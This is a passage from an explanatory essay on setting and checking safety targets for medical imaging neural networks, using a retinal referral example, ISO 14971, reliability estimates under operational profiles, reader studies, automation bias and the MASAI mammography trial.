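Two losses a year is an average, so even if every assumption is right, chance alone would produce three or more losses in about one year in three. To limit such years to no more than one in twenty, the hospital would have to lower the average to about 0.8, which would raise the required sensitivity to about 99.2%.

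A rate is also a better way to state the tolerable harm than a yearly count. If the limit were two people losing their sight each year, a hospital with twice as many patients would need a sensitivity of 99% rather than 98%, although each patient's risk at 98% would be the same in both hospitals. And if 50 hospitals of the original size bought the network and each tolerated two losses, 100 people a year could lose their sight, a total that a manufacturer or regulator might object to.

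The target depends heavily on the estimate that later checks catch half of the misses. The table changes only that estimate.

| Share of misses caught later | Urgent patients the network may miss each year | Required sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 20 | 98% |
| 80% | 50 | 95% |
| 90% | 100 | 90% |

A network with a sensitivity of 95% would be good enough for a clinic where later checks catch 80% of the network's misses, but would cause two and a half times the tolerable harm in a clinic where they catch half. A safety claim based on this calculation therefore has to specify the later checks as part of the clinical setting. If the hospital removes them, the claim no longer holds, even though the network hasn't changed.

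The share caught may also depend on the network. Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which could make staff less careful with patients the network hasn't flagged. Scans that are difficult for the network may also be difficult for people. Both effects would raise the required sensitivity. But the patients the network misses may have milder disease than other urgent patients, in which case fewer than 20% would lose sight. The IDx-DR trial gives some reason to expect this, since few of the patients that system missed had sight-threatening disease.

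### False alarms and the cut-off

To set the operating point, the hospital must limit the harm from false alarms as well as the number of missed patients, because a network that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. Suppose its urgent clinic can absorb 900 unnecessary referrals a year before they delay patients who need treatment. There are 9,000 patients who don't need urgent referral, so 9,000 × (1 − specificity) must not exceed 900, and the specificity must be at least 90%.

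The hospital can now look for a cut-off that meets both targets. At its looser setting, the invented network has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%, so it just passes. At its stricter setting, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 97%. It then raises only 270 false alarms but misses 100 urgent patients, ten of whom lose sight. If no setting met both targets, the hospital would have to reject the network or change the clinic, perhaps by adding urgent appointments or having someone recheck the unflagged scans.

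On the same figures, the looser cut-off prevents eight losses of sight a year but causes 630 extra false alarms, or about 79 for each loss prevented. Most people would probably accept that if the clinic had room for the extra patients.

### How much harm to tolerate

The hospital in the example simply chose its limit of two losses a year. ISO 14971, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, gives manufacturers a procedure for choosing such a limit but doesn't supply the number.

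Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer grades the severity and probability of each possible harm. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, shows a sample chart with four levels of severity, from minor to fatal, and five of probability, from improbable to frequent. Each combination counts as negligible, worth investigating for further reduction, or unacceptable. The manufacturer can choose other levels and can express probability per use, per device, per hour or within a population. In the worked example, the severity is permanent impairment and the probability is 2 in 10,000 patients.

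Whether that risk counts as acceptable depends on where the manufacturer drew the chart's boundaries. Van Vroonhoven points out that a chart alone is not a criterion of acceptability. Senior management has to set a policy for the criteria that takes account of regulations, standards, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. The criteria then go into the risk management plan, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to relax them if the device performs badly.

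Some regulations require manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible, or to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Under this rule, a manufacturer couldn't stop at 98% sensitivity just because that meets the calculated target. If a slightly looser cut-off gave a sensitivity of 99%, and the urgent clinic had room for the extra false alarms, the manufacturer would have to explain why it hadn't made the change. The rule helps prevent avoidable harm, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is too high.

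A hospital might instead require the network to be at least as safe as current care. If its clinicians now catch 95% of urgent patients, and the later checks and their consequences are the same as before, about five patients a year lose sight because of missed referrals. To keep losses at or below five, the network would need a sensitivity of at least 95%. This target differs from the accuracy comparison in the previous section if the network changes what happens afterwards. For example, if staff became less watchful once the network arrived, it would have to be more sensitive than the clinicians to keep losses at five.

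The third possibility is to weigh the risk against the benefit. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) explains that under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can use a benefit-risk analysis for a remaining risk that it doesn't judge acceptable and can't practicably reduce further. Suppose the hospital's patients wait two weeks for a specialist to read their scans, and eight of them lose their sight each year because of the wait, in addition to the five who lose it because of missed referrals. A network that gives same-day results prevents six of those eight losses, but its sensitivity is only 93%, so the cases it misses lead to seven others. Total losses fall from thirteen to nine, even though the network misses more patients than the clinicians do.

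The hospital could therefore defend a target of 98%, 95% or 93%, depending on which criterion it adopts. The 93% target is the hardest to defend to individual patients, because the people who lose sight because the network misses more cases are not the people who benefit from the shorter wait.

### A derivation from aviation

Aviation regulators' guidance sets a maximum probability for each severity of failure, a step that ISO 14971 leaves to manufacturers. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses such a limit to derive the required accuracy of a neural network, and shows more of the derivation than Paterson and colleagues do.

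Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a restricted area. A network looks for "No Entry" signs in images from a camera filming the route. The pilots are also watching for the signs, so the safety assessment classes a failure of the warning as minor, which allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. An analysis of how the system's parts could fail allocates 4 in 10,000 flights of this allowance to missed signs. Pai halves that figure because an aircraft is assumed to meet two signs on an average flight, giving a limit of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

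The system has time to examine 12 images of a sign while the aircraft can still stop safely, and it confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in any one image, and the images are independent, the requirement is:

> the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ < 0.0002

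Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 12 images contain a miss. The limit is reached when *p* is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network must detect the sign in at least 90% of images. According to the formula, the chance of missing a sign altogether is then about 1 in 20,000.

Pai acknowledges that successive images from a moving camera are not independent. He defends the formula as a way to set requirements but says that testers must not assume independence when they verify them. Testers must also check the confirmed detections against the original limit of 2 in 10,000, because glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses a given sign in all 12 images or in none, a miss rate of 10% per image means that the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai also leaves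 false alarms for later work and says that omitting them makes the current requirements too optimistic.

A hospital could copy the general method, which is to begin with a limit on harm, divide it among the parts of the system, and state every assumption. Several of the steps would not transfer:

- ISO 14971 has no equivalent of the aviation limit for each severity, so a hospital would first have to settle how much harm to tolerate.
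- The aircraft system reaches a very low failure rate with a fairly inaccurate network because it gets 12 chances to see each sign. A retinal patient usually gets one scan before the referral decision. The Moorfields system runs several copies of its networks, but they all analyse the same scan and may make the same mistake.
- Pai's source worked out the time available from the aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time. The time a patient has depends on the disease, the waiting list and whether the patient comes back when their sight gets worse, all of which are harder to measure.
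- An observer can settle whether a sign is there by looking, while specialists may disagree about whether a patient needs urgent referral.

### Whether the probabilities can support the target

Deriving a target from harm has an obvious weakness, because some of the inputs are guesses. Suppose the hospital in the worked example knows only that later checks catch between 30% and 70% of misses, and that between 10% and 30% of uncaught patients lose sight. The network needs a sensitivity of about 93.3% with the most favourable values and about 99.0% with the least favourable. Most networks that anyone would seriously propose might have sensitivities between those two figures. A manufacturer could also pick favourable values to help its product pass without saying anything demonstrably false.

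Supporters of the method can reply that a target based on clinicians' accuracy doesn't remove these uncertainties. A hospital that accepts 95% because its clinicians achieve 95% has implicitly accepted whatever harm results from the other 5%, without estimating it. A written calculation at least shows which estimates matter most, and so what to measure. The hospital could audit missed referrals to learn how many its staff catch. Until it has the results, it could use the pessimistic values and require 99%, or add a second check so that less depends on the network.

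These replies are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't make its result precise. A hospital with poor data should treat 98% as provisional and publish the range around it. It should also make or check the estimates about its own clinic, because it knows better than the manufacturer what its staff do after the network produces an output.

A more basic objection is that medical software engineers often decline to estimate a probability of failure at all. BSI's *Medical device software guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, which introduces a technical report from 2009, explains that software doesn't wear out and fail at random as a mechanical part does, and that the probability of a fault that contributes to harm is very difficult to estimate. It therefore advises manufacturers to concentrate on finding the faults that could lead to harm and, in most cases, to judge the risk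 by severity alone. If the retinal system's developers followed this advice for missed referrals, they would know that a miss can cause permanent loss of sight, but they would have no basis for choosing between 95% and 98%.

The advice suits conventional code better than it suits a network's diagnostic errors. Testers can't sample a program's undiscovered bugs, but they can run a network on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and count the misses. Pai also answers the point about randomness. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, but nobody knows which images will arrive next, so its failure probability is the combined probability of all the images it gets wrong. Aviation's software guidance also avoids failure probabilities and relies on careful development instead, so Pai is knowingly departing from the practice of his own field.

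Severity alone is still a sensible way to judge the rest of the product, such as the code that attaches each result to a patient's record. A bug there could send an urgent result to the wrong person, and a test of the network's sensitivity would not measure how often that happens. The network's miss count is a usable estimate of its failure probability only if the test scans resemble those the clinic will receive, in roughly the same proportions.

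## Failure probability under the expected mix of patients

The share of urgent patients a network misses depends on which urgent patients it is used on. Researchers in software reliability therefore make the expected mix of patients part of the claim, and set an upper limit on the probability that the network is wrong about the next patient. Engineers have long tested conventional software this way, and the idea isn't entirely new to medical imaging. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues used statistics inspired by reliability engineering to study a breast-screening tool.

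### Weighting errors by how often they will occur

An operational profile is the probability with which each kind of input will occur in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the profile with the network's errors in a quantity they call the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi):

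> pmi = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

Here *x* is a possible input, such as one OCT scan. I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies *x* and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile as a probability density. The integral is the total probability of the inputs that the network misclassifies. If a clinic could draw scans from the profile forever, the pmi would be the share that the network misclassified. Pai defined the failure probability of his aircraft warning system in the same way.

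Dong and colleagues take the ceiling on the failure probability from a safety analysis of the whole system, not from the formula. The hospital in the previous section similarly derived its 98% from how many losses of sight it would tolerate. In the reliability researchers' terms, the hospital claims that the probability of missing the next urgent patient is at most 2%.

### One network in two clinics

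Suppose a hospital sorts its urgent patients into three groups, and the network's chance of missing a patient differs from group to group. The figures in the table are invented.

| Urgent patients | Chance of a miss | Share at first clinic | Share at second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan, eye of ordinary shape | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Scan dimmed by a cataract | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Eye stretched by severe short-sightedness | 12% | 5% | 20% |

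The probability of a miss at each clinic is the sum of the three error rates, each multiplied by the group's share:

> First clinic: 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.020
>
> Second clinic: 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.041

The network just meets the 98% target at the first clinic. At the second its sensitivity is 95.9%, although the network, the cut-off and the error rate in each group are the same. If the second clinic also has 1,000 urgent patients a year, and later checks work as well as in the earlier calculation, about four people a year lose their sight instead of two.

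A test set could give the wrong answer for both clinics. Developers often collect a balanced set of cases, because they want the network to do well on every kind. With equal numbers from the three groups, the network would miss 5.7% of the urgent patients in the test. The testers could correct this without any new scans by reporting the error rate for each group and letting each clinic apply its own shares. (This assumes that the error rate within a group is the same at both clinics, which may not be true.)

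### The cell model

Three groups are easy to handle, but a network may behave very differently on two scans from the same group. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing the inputs much more finely, and Dong and colleagues extended the method to images. They explain it with a toy problem in which a network classifies points in a square.

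They first divide the square into cells small enough that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. The shortest distance they measure between two points with different labels is 0.004013 when the square has sides of length 1, so they make each cell 0.004 across, which gives 250 × 250 cells.

Next they estimate how likely each cell is to occur in use. They place a small smooth bump over every collected point and add the bumps together, a method known as kernel density estimation. Cells in crowded parts of the square get a high probability. This works only if the points were collected in proportion to how often they occur in real use.

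The third step is to estimate the network's error rate within each cell by drawing random points from the cell, running the network on them and counting how often it disagrees with the correct label. If the labelled data points in the cell all share one label, that label counts as correct. If their labels conflict, the network is cautiously assumed to be always wrong in that cell. If the cell contains no data, the majority vote of the network's own answers serves as the correct label.

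Finally, they multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use and add up the results:

> pmi = Σ (probability of cell *i*) × (error rate in cell *i*)

Both factors are estimates, so the calculation also includes a variance for the total. The upper confidence bound is the estimated total plus a multiple of the square root of that variance. The multiple is about 1.96 for a 97.5% bound.

For the toy problem, the estimated pmi is 0.489%. A plain average over the cells would be lower, at 0.298%, because the network makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where points are also most common. The published upper bound of 0.490% fits the formula only if the number listed as the variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

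A more serious problem is that the network got 1.8% of its test points wrong, nearly four times the estimated pmi. If the test points came from the same source as the others, their error rate is a direct estimate of the pmi, and the two figures should be close. The gap was larger in a second toy problem with sparse data, where the test error was 8.0% and the estimated pmi 0.83%. In a third, with dense data, the figures were 0.79% and 0.52%. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. The majority vote may be another cause, especially when data are sparse and more cells are empty. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote labels its answer correct and the cell counts as free of errors.

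### Applying the model to images

An image has too many pixels for anyone to examine every cell of the input space. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 or 16 in their main experiments, that keep its important features. They estimate the operational profile from those numbers, then turn the numbers back into images. They test the classifier on random variations of a limited sample of these images. The final estimate is an average that gives more weight to images that are more likely to occur in use.

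The weighting seems to count the profile twice. If developers collected the images in proportion to use, common kinds already appear more often in the sample. Suppose 80% of the images are common and 20% are rare, and each common image gets four times the weight of a rare one. Rare images then make up about 6% of the average instead of 20%, so a network that often fails on them looks safer than it is. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the sample from the collected data can introduce bias, and say that conventional checks on the sample can reduce it.

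The model can rank networks differently from an ordinary test. On CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network got 8.5% of the test images wrong, but its estimated pmi was 31.5%. Another network, trained on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes, got 16.3% wrong, but its estimated pmi was 9.7%.

Dong and colleagues argue that their estimate is more informative than a test score because it also covers inputs close to the test images. They summarise reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness, so a network must do well both on new images and on small variations of them. The CIFAR-10 results are a good reason to measure robustness, but 31.5% is the right failure probability only if images in real use vary the way the researchers varied them. For a claim about a particular clinic, a random sample of its scans with known diagnoses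 would be better evidence.

### Robustness evidence and formal proof

The robustness evidence in this model is the share of small variations around an image that the network still classifies correctly. The classifications must be correct as well as stable, because a network that labels every image "dog" is stable but useless. Dong and colleagues call robustness that counts only correct answers "astuteness".

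A formal proof checks whether a network gives the same answer for every variation of one image within a set distance, including any an attacker would choose. The result is yes or no, so a network that fails the check may still be right on almost all of those variations. Dong and colleagues compared a proof tool with their own estimates of the error rate around one test image for each of four networks. The tool could not verify any of the four. The estimates ranged from about 42% for the normally trained CIFAR-10 network to about 2 in 10²² for two others.

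Those tiny figures are less certain than a proof because they depend on a statistical method for rare events and on the assumption that all variations in a cell are equally likely. But for a safety claim about ordinary use, knowing the share of variations that cause errors is more useful than knowing only that such a variation exists. Neither method establishes how often a clinic will see an image like the one tested.

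Equally likely pixel changes are also a poor imitation of what goes wrong with medical images. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao used more realistic faults. They tested two common types of network on PathMNIST, a public set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. Its robustness score was 66.0% when the researchers put the images out of focus and 40.2% when they added motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored only 40.7% with motion blur.

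This 2026 study applies the robustness half of the approach to medical images, but without an operational profile. If the motion-blur score is treated as accuracy on blurred images, and every other image is clean, ResNet-18 would be wrong about 11.8% of the time in a laboratory where 5% of images are blurred, and about 24.5% of the time where 30% are blurred. A laboratory would have to measure its own share of blurred images to know which figure applies.

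A robustness claim also has to name the kind of variation it covers, because a network could pass a test for one kind and fail a test for another. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two robustness studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a kidney cancer classifier with deliberately altered images. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis network on one dataset and tested it on another with a different distribution.

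### The healthcare case study

For their own healthcare example, Dong and colleagues applied their model to CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The example doesn't involve images. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes CORONET's scale of four outcomes: discharge, admission, admission with oxygen, and death after admission with oxygen. The version Dong and colleagues tested was a decision tree, a series of branching questions, with 11 inputs and three possible outputs.

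They found that the tool became less reliable as they varied the patients' data more. They compared their estimates with those from 100,000 random samples and judged the two equivalent, though they published the results only as graphs. When the variations were very small, their method found rare errors more easily than random sampling did.

This is reasonable evidence that the calculation works for a small model, but weak evidence that it works for imaging networks, because 11 clinical measurements are far easier to divide into cells than a three-dimensional scan. The comparison also tests one calculation against another, so it can't confirm that the tool would fail at the estimated rate on future patients.

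### Patients outside the scope and errors in the test data

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate on intended patients would leave out some of the ways the system can fail. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, split a target for the failure probability into several parts. The three most relevant here are the result on test data, the quality of those data, and the chance that an input falls outside the intended scope. Together they give an upper limit:

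> failure probability ≤ (t + w) × (1 − s) + s

Here *t* is the highest failure rate consistent with the test results at the chosen confidence level, *w* is the probability that a test case has the wrong reference answer, and *s* is the probability that an input is out of scope. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case for both *w* and *s*: every test case with a wrong reference answer is a failure that the test missed, and the network fails on every out-of-scope input. They make the second assumption because nobody can test a representative sample of the inputs a system was not designed for.

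Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It may miss at most 0.2% of signs, and this must be shown with 99.99% confidence. If the data are perfect and the car never leaves the intended scope, the network has to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. If 0.1% of the labels could be wrong, it has to miss fewer than 64. If 0.05% of inputs are also out of scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or the signs have a new design, the failure rate in testing can be no more than 0.05%, a quarter of the original 0.2%.

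The same calculation works for the retinal system. Suppose tests support a miss rate of at most 2% among urgent patients. Wrong reference diagnoses could hide misses in another 0.5%, and 0.5% of urgent patients are out of scope because staff scan them on an unfamiliar type of machine. The upper limit on the overall miss rate is then (0.02 + 0.005) × 0.995 + 0.005, or about 3%. A hospital that considered only the test result would claim a sensitivity of 98% when its evidence supported only 97%, and the expected losses of sight could be three a year rather than two. To justify 98%, the test would have to show a miss rate of about 1%.

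The true failure probability may well be lower than this limit, because the network will probably get some out-of-scope patients right and some wrong reference answers will make it look worse than it is. But a hospital can't assume either without evidence. If more than 2% of its urgent patients were out of scope, failures on those patients alone would exceed the allowance under the worst-case assumption, even if the network never missed a patient within its scope.

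It would therefore be better to keep such patients away from the network or detect them. Kläs and colleagues suggest checking the car's location by GPS, and the retinal software could similarly reject scans from unapproved machines. They are much more sceptical of programs that flag unusual-looking inputs, because there is no representative set of out-of-scope inputs for measuring how many these programs catch. They still recommend them as a last line of defence, but without counting any benefit from them in the calculation.

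They give credit for warnings about likely errors within the intended scope. If the system flags 85 of about 200 failures, they credit it with catching only 30%, to allow for chance. A hospital could deduct flagged failures in the same way if its software marked doubtful scans and a specialist read each one in time.

*s* is the least well-supported number in the calculation. According to Kläs and colleagues, statistical methods alone usually aren't enough to estimate it, so it depends partly on expert judgement, which should be pessimistic. It also rises over time as conditions change, so the hospital would have to revise it.

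### Estimating the profile

The reliability view replaces the vague phrase "representative test data" with a profile that someone has to estimate, which is difficult for images. Dong and colleagues say that having to learn the profile from relatively sparse data is an inherent problem of their approach, and that developers often collect balanced data that don't match it. They say engineers can correct the mismatch by reweighting the data, adding simulated images or using records from similar products. They consider this manageable because the images don't need labels, and suggest updating the profile while the system is in use.

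If the compressed images lose the faint sign that separates an urgent case from a routine one, the estimated profile won't show how common that sign is. Collecting more unlabelled scans wouldn't fix this, even though a hospital can collect thousands of them cheaply.

Broad groups are a more practical compromise. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns systems built from several language models, divides inputs into separate groups by features that predict difficulty. It estimates each group's share from a log of past use and allows for uncertainty in those estimates. A retinal clinic could do the same, grouping images by quality, scanner type and known eye conditions.

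The uncertainty can matter even with only three groups. Suppose ten of the 200 urgent patients in the first clinic's log, or 5%, are severely short-sighted. The true share could plausibly be as high as 9%. If the extra four percentage points come from the group with clear scans, the probability of a miss rises from 2% to about 2.4%, and the network no longer meets the target.

Usage logs can also mislead. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that important groups may be sparse in them and that recorded feedback may be selective. It also describes an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, so they don't show any real user's profile.

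### What counts as one input

The pmi is a probability per input, and its definition treats successive inputs as independent. A robot's camera may capture the same object in dozens of nearly identical frames, so Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which the object first becomes large enough to classify. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each call to a classifier as one input. They acknowledge that successive calls may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

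A retinal clinic could calculate the miss rate per scan, eye, visit or patient. Suppose testers have five scans from each of 100 urgent patients, and the network misses every scan from two of them. The miss rate is 2% whether they count scans or patients, but 500 scans look like much stronger evidence than 100 patients. Counting scans also gives more weight to people with long-term disease who come back often. The patient is the better unit for the hospital's claim because the limit on harm is a number of people. The hospital then has to state in the claim how the clinic combines the results from a patient's two eyes.

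### Errors that do different amounts of harm

The basic pmi counts a false alarm and a missed urgent patient as one error each, so it has the same weakness as overall accuracy. A hospital that minimised only the pmi would choose the stricter of the invented network's two cut-offs, which is the more dangerous one.

Dong and colleagues reply that a safety claim should count only the errors that affect safety. In their example of a network that reads traffic lights, calling a red light green is a safety failure, while calling a green light red affects only performance. Salako and Muhammad go further and give false positives and false negatives separate probabilities. In their example, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" could mean anything from zero to four missed hazards. They found that even attempts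 to treat such data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Separate probabilities solve the problem of false alarms, but some missed patients are also more likely than others to lose their sight. In the earlier calculation, one in ten missed patients lost their sight, after allowing for later checks. Suppose the figure is one in five for patients with severe short-sightedness. At the first clinic, the network still misses 20 patients out of 1,000: eight with clear scans, six with cataracts and six with severe short-sightedness. Its sensitivity is still 98%, but the expected number of patients who lose their sight rises from 2 a year to 2.6. The hospital would need a stricter limit on misses in the severely short-sighted group, or a specialist to read those patients' scans whatever the network's output.

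## Safety shown by the system in clinical use

Once a specialist also reads some of the scans, the network's sensitivity alone no longer determines how many urgent patients the clinic misses. Clinical trialists and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) think this is true almost everywhere hospitals use imaging networks. Staff decide whether to believe the output, whom to call and how soon, so patient outcomes depend on both the network and the staff. A safety claim must therefore cover the two together, with the network's own performance figures as supporting evidence.

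The invented network from the earlier sections flags 188 of 1,000 patients, and 98 of those flags are correct. Since 100 of the patients are urgent, its sensitivity is 98%. The number of urgent patients a clinic acts on also depends on how staff respond to the flags. Almost half the flags are false alarms, so staff may learn to doubt them. If they dismiss five correct flags, the clinic acts on only 93 urgent patients. If staff at a second clinic trust the same network's flags and also recheck the other scans, they might find one of the two urgent patients it missed and act on 99.

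### Measuring patients' results

Researchers who hold this view set targets for the clinic's work as well as the network's output.

| Target | What testers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accuracy | Clinicians' sensitivity and specificity with and without the network | Leaves out what happens after the reading |
| Interval cancers | Cancers that come to light between screening rounds, after a screen that did not find them | Takes years to measure |
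| Delayed treatment | Time from the scan to the treatment a patient needed | Looks too good if missed patients are left out |
| Recall rate | Share of screened people called back for more tests | Doesn't show whether the right people came back |

Breast screening programmes use interval cancers as a main indicator of quality. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these cancers tend to be more aggressive and to need more invasive treatment than those found at screening. Some interval cancers grew after the screen, so even perfect reading would not eliminate them. Programmes also track recalls, because false alarms cause anxiety and unnecessary procedures, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out.

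The retinal clinic could claim that, with this version of the system in use, at least 98% of patients who need urgent treatment start it within two weeks. The count would have to include patients whose need the clinic discovered only later. This claim covers delays caused by a network error, a dismissed flag or a lost appointment letter. However, it is harder to test than the network's sensitivity, and if it failed, the clinic could not tell from the result alone which of the three had gone wrong.

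### Reader studies

The cheapest way to measure how well clinicians and the network perform together is a multi-reader, multi-case study. Several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of images with known diagnoses, both with and without the network's output. In the crossover version, half the readers start with the network and half without, and they switch after a break of several weeks to make them less likely to remember the images. In the sequential version, each reader records an opinion, sees the output and may then revise it. The sequential version is faster, but readers may take less care over a first opinion they know they can change.

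The analysis has to allow for the choice of readers as well as the choice of patients. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992), in *Receiver operating characteristic rating analysis*, developed a widely used method for this. Its central idea, written for the average gain from using the network, is:

> variance of the average gain = (reader variance ÷ J) + (case variance ÷ K) + (remaining variance ÷ JK)

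J is the number of readers and K is the number of cases. The first term reflects how much the gain varies between readers, and the second how much it varies between patients. Because every reader sees every image both ways, differences in readers' general skill and in image difficulty cancel out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the gain in sensitivity has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across readers and 25 across urgent patients, with 40 for the remaining variation. With five readers and 200 urgent patients, the standard error of the average gain is about 3.5 points. Doubling the number of patients reduces it to 3.1, while doubling the number of readers reduces it to 2.7. Adding images does not remove the uncertainty that comes from using only five readers to represent the clinicians who will use the product.

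A reader study is still a laboratory test. To save time, developers usually include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, which may make readers unusually alert. Readers' mistakes also don't harm patients, and they have no patients waiting.

### When clinicians follow a wrong output

The average gain can also hide what happens in the cases the network gets wrong. To test this, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

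| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment is strong evidence that clinicians do not automatically catch a network's mistakes when they review its output. It is weaker evidence about how often they miss mistakes in practice, because the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the second set, a far higher rate than most hospitals would accept. Radiologists might become more vigilant with a system that is wrong this often than with one that is almost never wrong.

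For the retinal clinic, this could affect the estimate that later checks catch half of the network's misses. If staff relied on the network so much that they caught only a fifth, 16 of the 20 patients missed each year would go undetected instead of ten. About three people a year would then lose sight instead of two, and the network would need a sensitivity of 98.75% to bring that number back to about two.

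A clinic can reduce this risk by changing when staff see the output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The software couldn't influence the first two readings, but radiologists still had to do both.

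### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of such a system is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the intervention group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

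The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups.

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
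| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit of 1.18 was just below the 1.20 allowed. The trial therefore supports the claim that the new arrangement is not much worse than double reading. It doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

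The gain in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. If some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them would raise sensitivity without benefiting the women concerned.

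Many of the extra cancers seem to have been clinically important. The panel notes that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular worry. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so any evidence of a survival benefit is indirect.

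The software also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it for that reason alone, since the trial found no sign that the reduction led to more false alarms or many more missed cancers. But the trial tested the software together with a specific reading procedure, so its result does not cover a hospital that uses the same software but has one radiologist read every mammogram, including those scoring 10.

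### The clinics in Thailand

A network can also do well in laboratory tests but receive unusable images in a clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. In earlier tests on stored photographs, the system had performed about as well as specialists. In the clinics, nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade.

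The developers set a high standard for image quality so that the system would not give results from unclear images. But staff had to send patients with rejected images to an eye specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected it to cause them unnecessary trouble.

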